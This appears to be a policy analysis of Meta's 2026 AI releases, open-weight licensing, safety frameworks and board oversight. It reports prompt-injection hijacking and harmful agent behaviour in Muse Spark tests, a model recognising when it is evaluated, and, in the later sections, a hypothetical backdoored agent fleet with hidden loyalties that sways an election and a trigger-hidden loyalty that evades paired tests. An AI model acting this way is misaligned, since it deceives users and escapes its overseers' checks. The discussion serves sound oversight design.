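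The API also gave people outside the company a more capable model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows the score on Cybench rising from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent. Meta could no longer rule out a "high risk" rating for hacking, and it kept that rating for chemical and biological weapons. The new version was still far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at complete attacks, succeeding in 0.5 per cent of attempts on one demanding test, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-5.5.

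Meta had fixed much of what would have worried people building agents. The rate of harmful behaviour in tests of agents fell from 47.7 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Hidden instructions had hijacked the first version in about one attempt in eight, but now worked less than 1 per cent of the time. Meta also adapted its refusals and monitoring to the API, and concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower".

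This fits Wang's explanation, because those safeguards stay in place as long as Meta runs the model itself. In practice, a "high risk" rating restricted how Meta could distribute a model, but Meta could still sell access to it.

### A quarter with almost no spare cash

Meta needed new income more than it had a year earlier. Meta (2026) reported that its operations brought in $31.86 billion in cash in the second quarter of 2026 and that it spent $31.08 billion on capital projects. That left $784 million of free cash flow, compared with $8.55 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Free cash flow had averaged roughly $12 billion over the previous eight quarters, according to Fortune (2026).

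Meta had plenty of money, with revenue up 28 per cent from a year earlier and $90.26 billion in cash and securities. But it borrowed $24.9 billion during the quarter and bought back none of its own shares, after spending $10.2 billion on them in the same quarter of 2025. It was also cutting about 8,000 jobs.

Zuckerberg said in the results that AI was "opening the door to entirely new enterprise opportunities", but Meta had so far earned very little from them. Advertising supplied $59.4 billion of the quarter's $60.8 billion in revenue, and the public API opened only after the quarter ended.

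Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 total. It had spent $50.9 billion by the end of June, so to reach even the lower figure it would have to spend another $79 billion in six months, more than it spent in all of 2025.

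## July to December 2026: Meta releases weights again but keeps its strongest model closed

In the summer of 2026, Meta had just begun to sell access to a closed model and was spending almost all the cash it earned on data centres. Zuckerberg returned to the argument about concentrated power in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), published on 28 July. He set out his case at length on 10 August in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. The same day, Meta released the weights of a small Muse model. In October it released those of a much larger one, but it kept its strongest model closed.

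### One superintelligence cannot serve everybody

On safety, Zuckerberg argues that a single superintelligence could not be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things and it would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He rejects the view that researchers who take enough time can align a single superintelligence, which means giving it the right goals, and that it will then look after everyone.

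Zuckerberg would rely on a balance of power instead. In a democracy, people and institutions with competing interests hold each other back, so nobody has to be wise enough to rule the rest. He thinks the same could happen with AI if everyone had a superintelligent agent that pursued its user's goals.

No AI can give both parents in a custody dispute what they want, however well its developers train it. This is a reason to avoid a single set of values, but it doesn't require many companies, because one company could run a billion agents, each acting for its own user. Zuckerberg does warn against leaving superintelligence to a few businesses, and he adds that the balance would be "further enhanced" if several leading laboratories had models with different values. But as with his 2025 letter, a few companies could deliver most of what he asks for.

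He also has to explain why people could count on their agents' loyalty. He argues that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against them, so if billions of people use such agents and scrutinise them, the laboratories must have solved alignment. That does not follow, because billions of people use social networks without having settled whether the networks serve their interests. Users can judge only the behaviour they see, and Apollo Research had found in its tests that Muse Spark often recognised when someone was evaluating it.

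### The lawyer, the hacker and the business

Zuckerberg supports the argument with three thought experiments. In each, he imagines first that only one person or business has superintelligence, and then that everyone does.

He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. One person with superintelligence for computer security could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to repair their systems and make them safer than they are now. A single business with superintelligence would beat all its competitors, but if everyone had it, more people could create new things and prosperity would spread more widely.

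The future is more likely to fall somewhere between power for "everyone" and power for "one person", with nearly everyone able to use the same model and some able to run far more of it. Meta plans something like this. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, while those who want more computing power will pay for it through "a dynamic auction mechanism". He says this will keep prices as low as possible and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have as well as how much they stand to gain.

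Suppose a company lets 10,000 flats and charges each departing tenant $300 for cleaning. One tenant sues, and both sides use the same superintelligent AI model as their lawyer. The tenant has $300 at stake and would be foolish to spend more than that on extra computing power. If the ruling will apply to every flat, the company has $3 million at stake. It can get better legal work from the same model by paying for it to study every similar judgment, rehearse the hearing thousands of times and search the tenant's papers for a mistake.

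The tenant is still much better off than with no lawyer. If the charge is plainly illegal, a good lawyer can show this with little effort, and the company's extra work will achieve little. The tenants' agents might also find one another and bring a joint case. Courts could therefore become fairer than they are today despite unequal computing power, as long as extra effort soon stops helping. Extra effort is most likely to keep helping in close or complicated cases.

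Unequal access to computing power may even be useful in computer security. If governments and large software companies have most of the computing power, they can search for weaknesses faster than criminals can. But fixes take time to reach every machine, and Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox showed how an attacker can exploit that delay.

Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure". If he is right, an attacker with the same model will find far fewer weaknesses to exploit. Until then, he proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers who can help it repair critical systems. This would help a power station more than a small clinic with old software. He thinks places like the clinic will be safer if their own staff have capable models, and points out that companies such as Hugging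 Face had recently used open models to repair weaknesses during security incidents.

Unequal computing power weakens the business example most. A lawsuit ends, and a program has a limited number of security holes, but Zuckerberg writes that the number of valuable things superintelligence can invent for someone is unlimited. He also writes that computing power will always be finite. If both are true, a company that can buy more computing power can keep inventing more than its competitors. A corner shop would still gain from having the same model as a supermarket chain, and might do things it could never afford before. The economy as a whole could well become richer and more inventive while the chain kept all its power over the shop.

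### A different balance from the one in 2024

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg described a balance in which governments and big institutions kept criminals in check by running the same models at a larger scale. In 2026 he wanted a balance that "favors individuals" over institutions.

He has also kept the older idea about misuse, writing that society must make sure its defenders always have more power and resources than the people they are trying to stop. He says defenders will have more computing power, and "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well". The point about models is new. He no longer assumes that everyone has the same ones, which fits a policy of withholding the best.

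The two balances conflict, because a government strong enough to stop any criminal may also be strong enough to oppress its citizens. For example, a model that helps officials repair a power station could also help them break into a journalist's phone. Zuckerberg discusses this danger under the heading of government tyranny. He would protect people with fully private agents, and he wants restrictions on individuals only when they are "truly required". But he would also give the government new models before the public gets them, and he accepts that it may need "some period of advantage" in using them.

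He proposes fewer checks on the power of companies. He writes that people check businesses as well as governments, but he does not explain how Meta's users would check Meta. The only check he proposes is a plan to give Meta's board a say over releases.

In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that AI was so competitive that Meta would lose little by giving a model away. In the essay he still calls AI "likely the most competitive industry in history", in which companies copy each other's innovations within months, but now concludes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He is writing about America's position against other countries, but the same reasoning applies to Meta and OpenAI. A company that accepts this reasoning has a strong reason to delay an open release by at least two months.

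### Who would get the improvements

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for his theory. An AI that could improve itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. On his figure, it could then outweigh the rest of the world using 1 per cent of the world's computers, because they would do as much work as 100 per cent do now, and everyone else would have only the other 99 per cent.

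He thinks any laboratory that refuses to let its AI improve itself will fall behind. He proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while still committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

By his own figures, a majority of the computers would not be enough. If people's agents ran on 90 per cent of them and the self-improving AI ran on 10 per cent with a hundredfold advantage, the AI would outweigh all those agents by about eleven to one. People would keep control only if their agents received the same improvements at nearly the same time, and the companies that own the computers would decide whether that happened.

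This is a strong reason to release models. Publishing the weights would let any company with computers run the improved model, though it would not give people more computers. Users would then not have to rely on one laboratory to pass the improvements on. Zuckerberg does not draw this conclusion. He hopes several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another, though he doubts anyone can count on their AI being benevolent.

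He does defend open source in general terms, as a force for "empowering people" and against harmful centralisation. He also opposes restricting Americans' access to foreign open models, because this would leave them with worse AI and centralise it further. His opposition is evidence of his sincerity, since such a restriction would have removed Meta's strongest open-weight competitors from its home market. But it would also have been inconvenient for Meta if Bloomberg's sources were right that Wang's team had used Alibaba's Qwen to train Avocado.

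Zuckerberg wrote that, now that MSL was running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon." By writing "resume," he conceded that Meta had stopped, and "some" left the company free to choose which models to release.

### Five models in ten weeks

Meta released the first open model, Muse Glimmer, that same day. It is meant to run agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. It has 30 billion weights, so a heavily compressed copy takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good home computer. Its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, alter and sell software with few conditions. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

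Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, reports that Meta distilled Glimmer, a smaller and weaker model, from Muse Spark. The latest version of Muse Spark at the time, 1.2, had come out on 5 August. It was an update aimed at programming, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, and Meta had trained it together with Muse Code, its programming agent. When Meta released Glimmer, Wang said the company was preparing to publish the weights of 1.2 as well.

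In the meantime, customers could use Muse Spark 1.2 for much less money if they let Meta train on their prompts and the model's responses, according to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*. Developers of open-weight models usually don't get this data, so running a model as a service can be worth more to Meta than the fees it collects.

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reported that Wang called the model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every Chinese model then available. Constantin warned that such comparisons are hard to check. Meta had not decided whether to release the model's weights.

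Muse Wonder and a version called Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October, two months after an essay about superintelligence for everyone. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces them as the company's most capable models, trained at its new Prometheus data centre. Developers could pay to use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, but only subscribers to Muse Code could use Muse Wonder Full. Meta also planned to add Muse Wonder to its Muse assistant, for paying subscribers first. Most people would have to wait or use the specialised models that Meta said it would later develop from Muse Wonder for all the assistant's users.

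Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Some observers suspected that Meta had damaged the model while making it safe to release, because it scored lower than Muse Spark 1.3, which had come out earlier. Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had started from 1.2, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms this in its title. Compared with 1.2, the extra safety training had lowered the model's score by only one point on an index that combines many tests.

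By the time outsiders got the weights, Meta had been selling the model for ten weeks and had improved on it twice. Ten weeks is slightly longer than the two-month lead Zuckerberg had called so valuable.

### How good the open model is

Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model, like Llama 4, and uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights at each step. Meta showed it running on two linked Apple Mac Studio desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them. The computers must hold all the weights in memory, but they run the model at a bearable speed because they read so few at a time. Few people own two such machines, but a small firm or a university department could buy them.

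Everyone else can use a hosting company. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven services that offered the model from the first day, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Nebius.

The title of Meta's announcement was accurate in October. On JobBench, a test of agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, about twice as high as two American rivals, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab (31.1) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (27.2). These figures come from Meta's own table, as reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026).

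The best Chinese models were stronger at programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 85, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Muse Spark Open came first, with 89.2, on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which of 220 software tools to use for a task described in ordinary language. This strength was useful for people building agents, though Meta chose which tests to publish.

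Lambert looked at the broader index and placed the model above GLM-5.2, close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. Even so, he estimated that the week's releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models. He counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American start-up Reflection.

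Meta's release added little capability for anyone already using Kimi K3, but it gave a much better option to the many organisations that do not want to use a Chinese model. Lambert has repeatedly found that people adopt Western open-weight models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. Meta's model was briefly the best American option, but by 3 December Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo higher.

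Muse Wonder was much stronger. Lambert judged that on traditional tests the Wonder models trailed only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Zuckerberg had predicted in 2024 that Llama would catch up with the leading models. Meta had now done so with Muse Wonder, but it did not release the model's weights.

Test scores may also understate how much Meta held back. The company compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had focused on late in training and on tasks it had not. Both models did better on each set when given more time to reason. But at a given score on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict. Meta attributes this to the larger model that Muse Wonder Full was built from. Meta chose the tasks and was advertising the new model, so the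 size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is plausible. If Meta is right, a smaller open model that matches a large closed one on popular tests may still do worse on tasks it wasn't trained for.

### The licence and its $20 million threshold

Meta wrote a new licence for the larger model, the Muse Model License, instead of using Apache 2.0. Its "limited commercial terms", as Meta calls them, let many developers use the model for free. Anyone who builds a product on the model must say so. Like Llama 2's licence, it prohibits military uses and use in critical infrastructure.

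Published accounts of the main commercial term disagree. According to Riley, a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. According to Lambert, any company that deploys the model needs one if its whole business brings in more than $20 million a month. A hosting company with revenue of $60 million a year, or $5 million a month, would therefore need Meta's agreement on Riley's account but not on Lambert's. A supermarket chain that used the model in its shopping app would need it only on Lambert's account, because it has far more than $20 million a month in revenue but does not sell access to the model.

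Both versions affect many more companies than Meta's limit of 700 million monthly users for Llama did. If Riley is right, the new term fits the purpose Zuckerberg described to Patel in 2024, which was to get a share of the money cloud companies made by reselling Llama. Lambert says other developers of open models use similar terms to get a share of hosts' revenue.

A fee for hosts may help pay for Meta's next open model. But most customers need a host to use the current model without depending on Meta, and the hosts compete with Meta, which sells its own models through its API. If hosts need Meta's agreement, Meta has some influence over their prices and over who may enter the market, which it would not have under Apache 2.0.

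Lambert adds that the licence's conditions extend to the model's outputs and to other models derived from it, so developers cannot be sure that they may safely train on text it generates. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's August essay, in which he defended distillation and wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He was concerned then that American rules might hold back American open models, but Meta's new licence may itself hold back anyone who tries to learn from Meta's models.

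The terms may matter less in practice than they appear to. Lambert expects many companies to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, and he notes that almost nobody obeys the rule about labels. A start-up can probably accept this uncertainty, but a bank's lawyers may not. The licence allows a company to use the model for its own research and internal work.

### The European exemption

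Constantin suggests that European law rewards the way Meta has divided its models between open and closed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to the AI Office, which oversees them. Article 53 exempts models that are genuinely free and open. But models with "systemic risk", the law's term for those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must meet every obligation whatever their licence. In principle, then, a developer can reduce its paperwork by opening its weaker models, but not by opening its strongest.

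The exemption fits Muse Glimmer well, because the model is small and its licence is very permissive. Muse Spark Open is much less certain to qualify. Its licence forbids some uses and requires certain companies to make a separate agreement, so it may not count as free and open. The model may also be too capable for the exemption. Meta could not rule out a "high risk" rating for Muse Spark 1.1 before adding safeguards, and Muse Spark Open comes from a later version. However, the EU applies its own test, so Meta's rating does not determine whether the model qualifies.

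There is also little sign that the paperwork influenced Meta's choice. Meta had already offered a closed model, Muse Spark, in Europe and published a *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for it. In a similar form for its image model, Meta (2026) answered "No" to whether it had signed the EU's code of practice, which Constantin describes as a guide to complying with the law. Companies that break the rules face fines of 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or about $6 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue, so a company worried mainly about European regulators would probably have signed.

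Eight days before Meta's release, Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. Alibaba has open models to promote, but the point is reasonable. A European company that uses Muse Wonder depends on an American supplier, while one that downloads Muse Spark Open or Qwen can keep its copy if relations with the United States or China get worse.

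### Selling a model and keeping it

When Meta released Muse Spark Open, Wang stated the policy more plainly than Zuckerberg had. He said Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing "both safety and capabilities". He did not explain what he meant by capabilities. He may have meant that stronger models are more dangerous, but since he listed safety separately, he may have meant that they are worth more to Meta.

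Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had warned in his essay about "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". He called this the most dangerous scenario for the balance of power, even if a lab justified it as responsible. In September he told the Sources podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models without releasing them. Constantin, who reports the remark, considers it nearly the opposite of what Wang said.

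The two statements are compatible if selling access to a model means a company is not keeping it to itself. Zuckerberg's essay supports this reading. He feared a single superintelligence that no other system could check, and other people can run their own agents on a model they rent. He promised to make Meta's technology widely available, free or as cheap as possible, but promised only "some" open-source models. He was probably thinking of laboratories that use their best models internally and offer the public nothing comparable. By that standard, Meta did what he asked when it began selling access to Muse Wonder.

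But the standard is much lower than the one he set in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell access to their models, and in 2024 that did not reassure him. He compared the owners of closed models with Apple, although anyone could buy an iPhone. If selling access is now enough, his old complaint applies only to models that nobody outside the laboratory can use, and not to his rivals' products or his own.

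Access to a model is also a weaker check on power than a copy of its weights. A campaigner might use Muse Wonder to investigate how Meta targets advertisements, but Meta runs the model and could refuse the requests or close the account. Competition between laboratories gives some protection, because the campaigner could turn to Anthropic or Google, but it gives much less if they all forbid the same use.

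Selling access to a model also doesn't show what a company does with it before launch, or how much of its computing power the company devotes to AI self-improvement. A company could sell an older model to everyone while using a better one to develop the next. These dangers were behind Zuckerberg's warning.

Wang also said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. If his forecast holds and Meta keeps its strongest model closed, much of the world will use models that are weaker than the ones Meta sells. But customers who object to the price of Muse Wonder can move to Muse Spark Open on another company's computers, an option that Muse Spark's first customers lacked in April. They will lose some ability by switching. How much they lose will depend on what Meta releases next, and Wang said only that it intended to keep releasing good open models.

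## How Meta's safety rules and board treat its own power over AI

Meta decides which of its models outsiders may copy. In April 2024 Zuckerberg declined to tell Patel in advance which abilities would stop a release. A month later Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which AI companies promised to publish rules on when a model is too dangerous to release. Meta published its rules in February 2025. They cover in detail what criminals and hostile states might do with a powerful model and what the model might do by itself, but they do not cover what Meta or its leaders might do with one.

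### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

The *Frontier AI Framework*, which Meta (2025) published on 3 February 2025, covers two areas: hacking, including large-scale fraud, and chemical and biological weapons. In each area, Meta identifies a disaster it wants to prevent and describes a way it could happen, which it calls a threat scenario. In one scenario, a small group with little training learns to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need in order to help and tests for them. It uses the results to rate the model's risk as moderate, high or critical.

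Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark's launch, keeps this method and adds a third area, loss of control. Meta defines this as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain the ability to do so. For now, Meta looks for two kinds of failure: losing the ability to judge a model's safety before launch, and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. More demanding tests begin once a model can, for example, reliably complete programming tasks that would take a professional two hours.

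| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| A "high" rating means | The model gives significant help towards a threat scenario | The model could be a material factor in a threat scenario |
| What follows | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
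| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Open weights | Meta intends to keep releasing models openly | Meta drops that statement and adds tests for open models |

In practice, the new labels are less of a retreat than they appear. Even under the 2025 rules, Meta could release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta also changed the label for critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations", but in 2026 it still promises not to develop a critical-risk model further without adequate safeguards.

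The rules became stricter in another respect. In 2025 a model counted as critical only if an attack would not happen without that model. Muse Spark could hardly have met that definition, because it did about as well on attack tasks as a model anyone could already download. Under the 2026 rules a model can be high-risk if it is merely a material factor. Meta also changed how it decides which disasters to consider. In 2025 a disaster had to be impossible to cause with any existing tools, but now it only has to be impossible for someone without general-purpose AI. As a result, a disaster stays on Meta's list even if another company carelessly releases a model that makes it possible.

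Some of the limits Meta gives as examples are lenient. It would accept a score of up to 50 per cent on a test called Agent Misalignment, apparently the one on which Muse Spark did harm in 47.7 per cent of runs. On a test of dangerous biological questions, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, but this minimum falls to 40 per cent when someone uses typical tricks to get round its training. Meta says it may revise these numbers.

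Meta also rewrote its statements about openness. In 2025 it said that, in line with the framework's procedures, "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". In April 2026 it removed this sentence without mentioning the removal in its list of key changes. It still praises openness for letting outsiders examine a model, but now promises to share weights only where the framework allows.

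Safety does not explain the deletion very well, because the original intention already depended on a model passing Meta's checks. Meta did add extra tests for open models for safety reasons. Before releasing weights, it will train the model further in dangerous subjects to see how capable someone else could make it. It will also assume that attackers can retrain an open model but can only send requests to a closed one.

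In October 2026 Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met the release thresholds of a third set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In the announcement, it described these rules as covering "the most severe risks" but did not name the risks or say who had approved the release. Meta published test results with the weights and said a full evaluation report would follow soon. If outsiders find a mistake in that report, Meta will not be able to take the weights back.

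### Who decides

In the 2025 framework, Meta left release decisions to an unnamed group of leaders. The April 2026 version names two positions: the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him. Meta says in one passage that either can approve a model, and in another that the Chief AI Officer must approve it.

This makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but Wang also runs the lab that builds the models. He has to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic while judging whether a model that might help him do so is safe to launch. The same two people confirm any changes to the rules.

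Employees who think Meta has broken the rules can report it anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. But Meta sends every report to the same two executives as well as to its internal governance team, so a report that Wang ignored a bad test result would go to Wang himself. The April framework gives the board of directors only general oversight of whether products comply with company rules and the law, and no vote on any model.

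### Power that falls outside the rules

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg warned that people would be worse off if a small number of "individuals, businesses, governments, or AI itself" held the power of superintelligence. Meta's April framework deals with power held by AI itself, but neither it nor the 2025 version addresses the power that Meta, its leaders or a government customer could gain.

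A few provisions come close to addressing Meta's own power over AI. Meta promises to publish a description of how it wants its models to behave, including a "lack of coercive power-seeking behavior", but this concerns a model that seeks power for itself. The definition of loss of control also wouldn't cover three executives with complete command of an AI that nobody else could resist, because humans would still be in control of it.

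Meta also plans to protect its weights from outsiders and from insiders who might steal or tamper with a model. Under the framework, Meta's leaders supervise access, although they could misuse a model without stealing it. Another provision requires Meta to assess the risks of using its models internally and, where appropriate, give the authorities a summary. That could be a useful check on what a company does with a model before launch. But it covers only the risks in the framework, so Meta would not have to report that a private model was giving its leaders an enormous advantage over everybody else.

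The framework mentions governments as possible attackers and as experts who can help Meta assess threats, but not as customers. This omission matters more now that Zuckerberg has proposed giving the US government unfinished versions of new models. The framework's list of ways to deploy a model, which Meta does not present as complete, includes giving a final version to a few vetted outsiders but has no option for an unfinished one.

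One reason for the omission may be that Meta's safety rules cover only disasters that either strike immediately or cannot be undone, and for which Meta can simulate a scenario. Meta acknowledges that harms that develop gradually can also be catastrophic, but leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes". Most ways Meta could become too powerful are gradual. For example, its assistant might favour Meta's interests slightly more each year while billions of people came to depend on it.

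A safety framework could reasonably leave out the company's own power over AI. A lab can test whether a model helps someone make a virus, but it has no comparable test for whether its company has too much influence. Competition law and elections exist partly to deal with that question, and few people would want Meta to judge its own influence.

Meta could, however, include a sudden abuse of power without changing its criteria. Suppose many government departments use the same AI agents, and someone at the company that made them has secretly trained them to obey him. During a disputed election, the agents delay one side's messages and give officials false legal advice. Meta could simulate this. The harm could be catastrophic, nobody could do it on that scale without AI, and it might be impossible to reverse because the people trying to undo it would be relying on the same agents.

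### How a check for hidden loyalties might work

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve its user. Meta could forbid the release of any model that secretly favours the company, its leaders or a customer. The rule would also help to test the promise Zuckerberg made in his essay when he defined alignment as helping each person achieve "their goals, not ours".

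That promise matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. Meta designed Muse Wonder to remember important details about its user across conversations and to keep working on a difficult task by trying different approaches. It is supposed to check with the user before important actions, but an agent with a hidden loyalty could do a lot of damage through actions that seem too minor to check.

Testers could begin with pairs of requests that differ only in who would benefit. In one pair, a city official asks the model to compare two bids for a computing contract, first with one bid under Meta's name and then with the same bid under a rival's. In another, a journalist asks for the weak points in a plan by Mark Zuckerberg, and then in the same plan by the head of another company.

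Suppose the testers try 1,000 pairs, and judges who cannot see the names decide which answer in each pair is more favourable. If the model has no preference, Meta should get the more favourable answer in about 500. If it gets 600, luck is a very unlikely explanation. There might still be a legitimate reason for the difference, such as Meta's record on similar contracts, so the testers would have to compare Meta with several rivals and read the answers.

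Meta already does something similar for politics. In April 2026 it reported that it had tested Muse Spark for ideological bias and found it among the best models at avoiding it. A model could pass that test by treating left and right equally and still favour Meta over both.

Paired requests would catch a crude loyalty, but they could easily miss one that someone had trained the model to hide until it sees a certain phrase or date, since testers are unlikely to guess the phrase. A model that recognises tests, as Muse Spark often did, might also behave better during them.

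The rule would therefore have to cover how Meta makes its models as well as how they behave. Meta could record every change to the training data and to its models' standing instructions, require people from two separate teams to approve each change, and let outside inspectors read the record. The inspectors could also check that the version people use is the one they tested, since Meta gave LMArena a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it released to the public.

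The same inspectors could oversee the unrestricted versions that Meta makes for safety tests. Testers need these versions, but an executive could also use them to get help with something the public version would refuse. Meta could log who uses them and why, and do the same for any special version it makes for a government.

If Meta released a model's weights, outsiders could run the paired tests on their own copy, but only inspectors could read Meta's training records. Those inspectors would need to report to someone Meta's leaders could not dismiss.

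### A board that Zuckerberg can replace

Zuckerberg wrote in August that it was not in his interest, Meta's or the world's for "me or anyone else to be a sole decision-maker" on how to deploy superintelligence. Meta was therefore "implementing a governance structure" in which its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

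This would be a considerable change from April, when Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk controlled both the rules and the releases. But Zuckerberg left out several details that would determine how much power the board's directors have. If they must approve the criteria, they can presumably reject them, but if they only review each release, they may be limited to commenting on it, perhaps after the launch. He did not say whether they could stop a release or who would test the models for them. If all their information comes from MSL, they can judge only what MSL chooses to show them.

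The plan also covers only the safety of releases. The board would have nothing to decide if a model met the safety criteria and Meta kept it closed for commercial reasons. It would also have nothing to decide if Meta kept its strongest model for internal use, although Zuckerberg called that kind of secrecy the most dangerous scenario in his essay.

It is unclear whether the plan has taken effect. When Meta released Muse Spark Open two months after the essay, it said the model had met its thresholds but did not mention the board. This is only weak evidence of a delay, since companies seldom describe board meetings in product announcements. The full evaluation report should be more informative, because the April framework requires such reports to describe the internal process that led to a model's release. If the directors reviewed Muse Spark Open, Meta should say so there.

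Even if the board has all the powers Zuckerberg described, he has power over the board. He calls Meta "a founder-controlled company", and he holds a majority of the shareholder votes because his special shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If someone owned a tenth of a company in such shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, that person would have 100 votes to the others' 90. Shareholders elect the directors, so Zuckerberg can decide who sits on the board. If the directors blocked a model he wanted to launch, he could replace them at the next election.

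Zuckerberg might never need to, because he can support board candidates who are likely to agree with him. Meta calls its board independent. In company law and stock-exchange rules, that usually means a director has no job at the company and no significant business with it, so an independent director can still owe the seat to Zuckerberg.

Zuckerberg points out that the chief executives of all the leading laboratories have extensive authority over releases, but most chief executives have to worry about losing their jobs. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, although he was back within days. Meta's directors could also vote to remove Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his shares to elect directors who would reappoint him.

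Even if somebody else chose the directors, they would still owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the people who use its AI. Those duties might mean that a conscientious director should approve a model that passed every safety test and made Meta far more powerful.

The plan could still make a difference. The April framework let Wang approve a model that his own laboratory had built, but the new plan would also require him to satisfy directors who had not spent months working on it and would not share the blame for a late launch. Directors can ask for another test or ask why a result has changed since the last draft, so the laboratory would have a reason to answer such questions before it asks for approval.

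The plan would also make it harder for Zuckerberg to get his way. At present, if he tells Wang to release a doubtful model, outsiders may never hear of it. Under the plan, if the board refused the release, he would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and either would leave records that a court or a congressional committee could demand. A director who resigned could explain why. Zuckerberg has tolerated a great deal of criticism, but it could also make it harder for Meta to recruit researchers and sell its models to cautious businesses.

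Zuckerberg may have good reasons to want such a limit. If a government asked for a version of Muse Wonder without safeguards, the limit would let him answer that the board had to agree. His control as founder could also support the directors, because investors who want a quick return on Meta's data centres cannot force a launch as long as he sides with the board.

The board is therefore a plausible check on haste and carelessness, which are probably the more common dangers, but a poor check on Zuckerberg himself if he is determined to do something. He could strengthen it by giving up some of his power in writing. For example, he could promise that if a director blocks a release, he will vote for that director's re-election for the next five years. He could also extend the board's review to models that Meta uses only internally.

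### The outside auditors

Outside auditors might be harder for Zuckerberg to control. In September 2026 Meta and other leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), it provides for four layers of oversight, and the commitments include internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards. The accord partly meets the call in Zuckerberg's essay for an industry-wide version of his plan for the board.

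Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Meta and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so Meta will have to hire its auditor before it knows the standards.

An audit compares what a company does with what it is supposed to do, so the auditors' findings will depend largely on those standards. If they check Meta against its own framework, they can find out whether it ran the tests it promised, reported them honestly and waited for safeguards to work. That would be valuable because outsiders now have to take much of this on trust. But the April framework has no rule about Meta's own power for the auditors to apply. They could give the company a clean report even if a model had a hidden loyalty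 to Meta's leaders, as long as the model passed the tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control.

According to Open Magazine, Zuckerberg stressed at the White House that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. But a model with a hidden loyalty would also work as someone at the company intended. To catch it, auditors would have to ask whose intentions it served, and they would need access to training records and logs as well as finished models.

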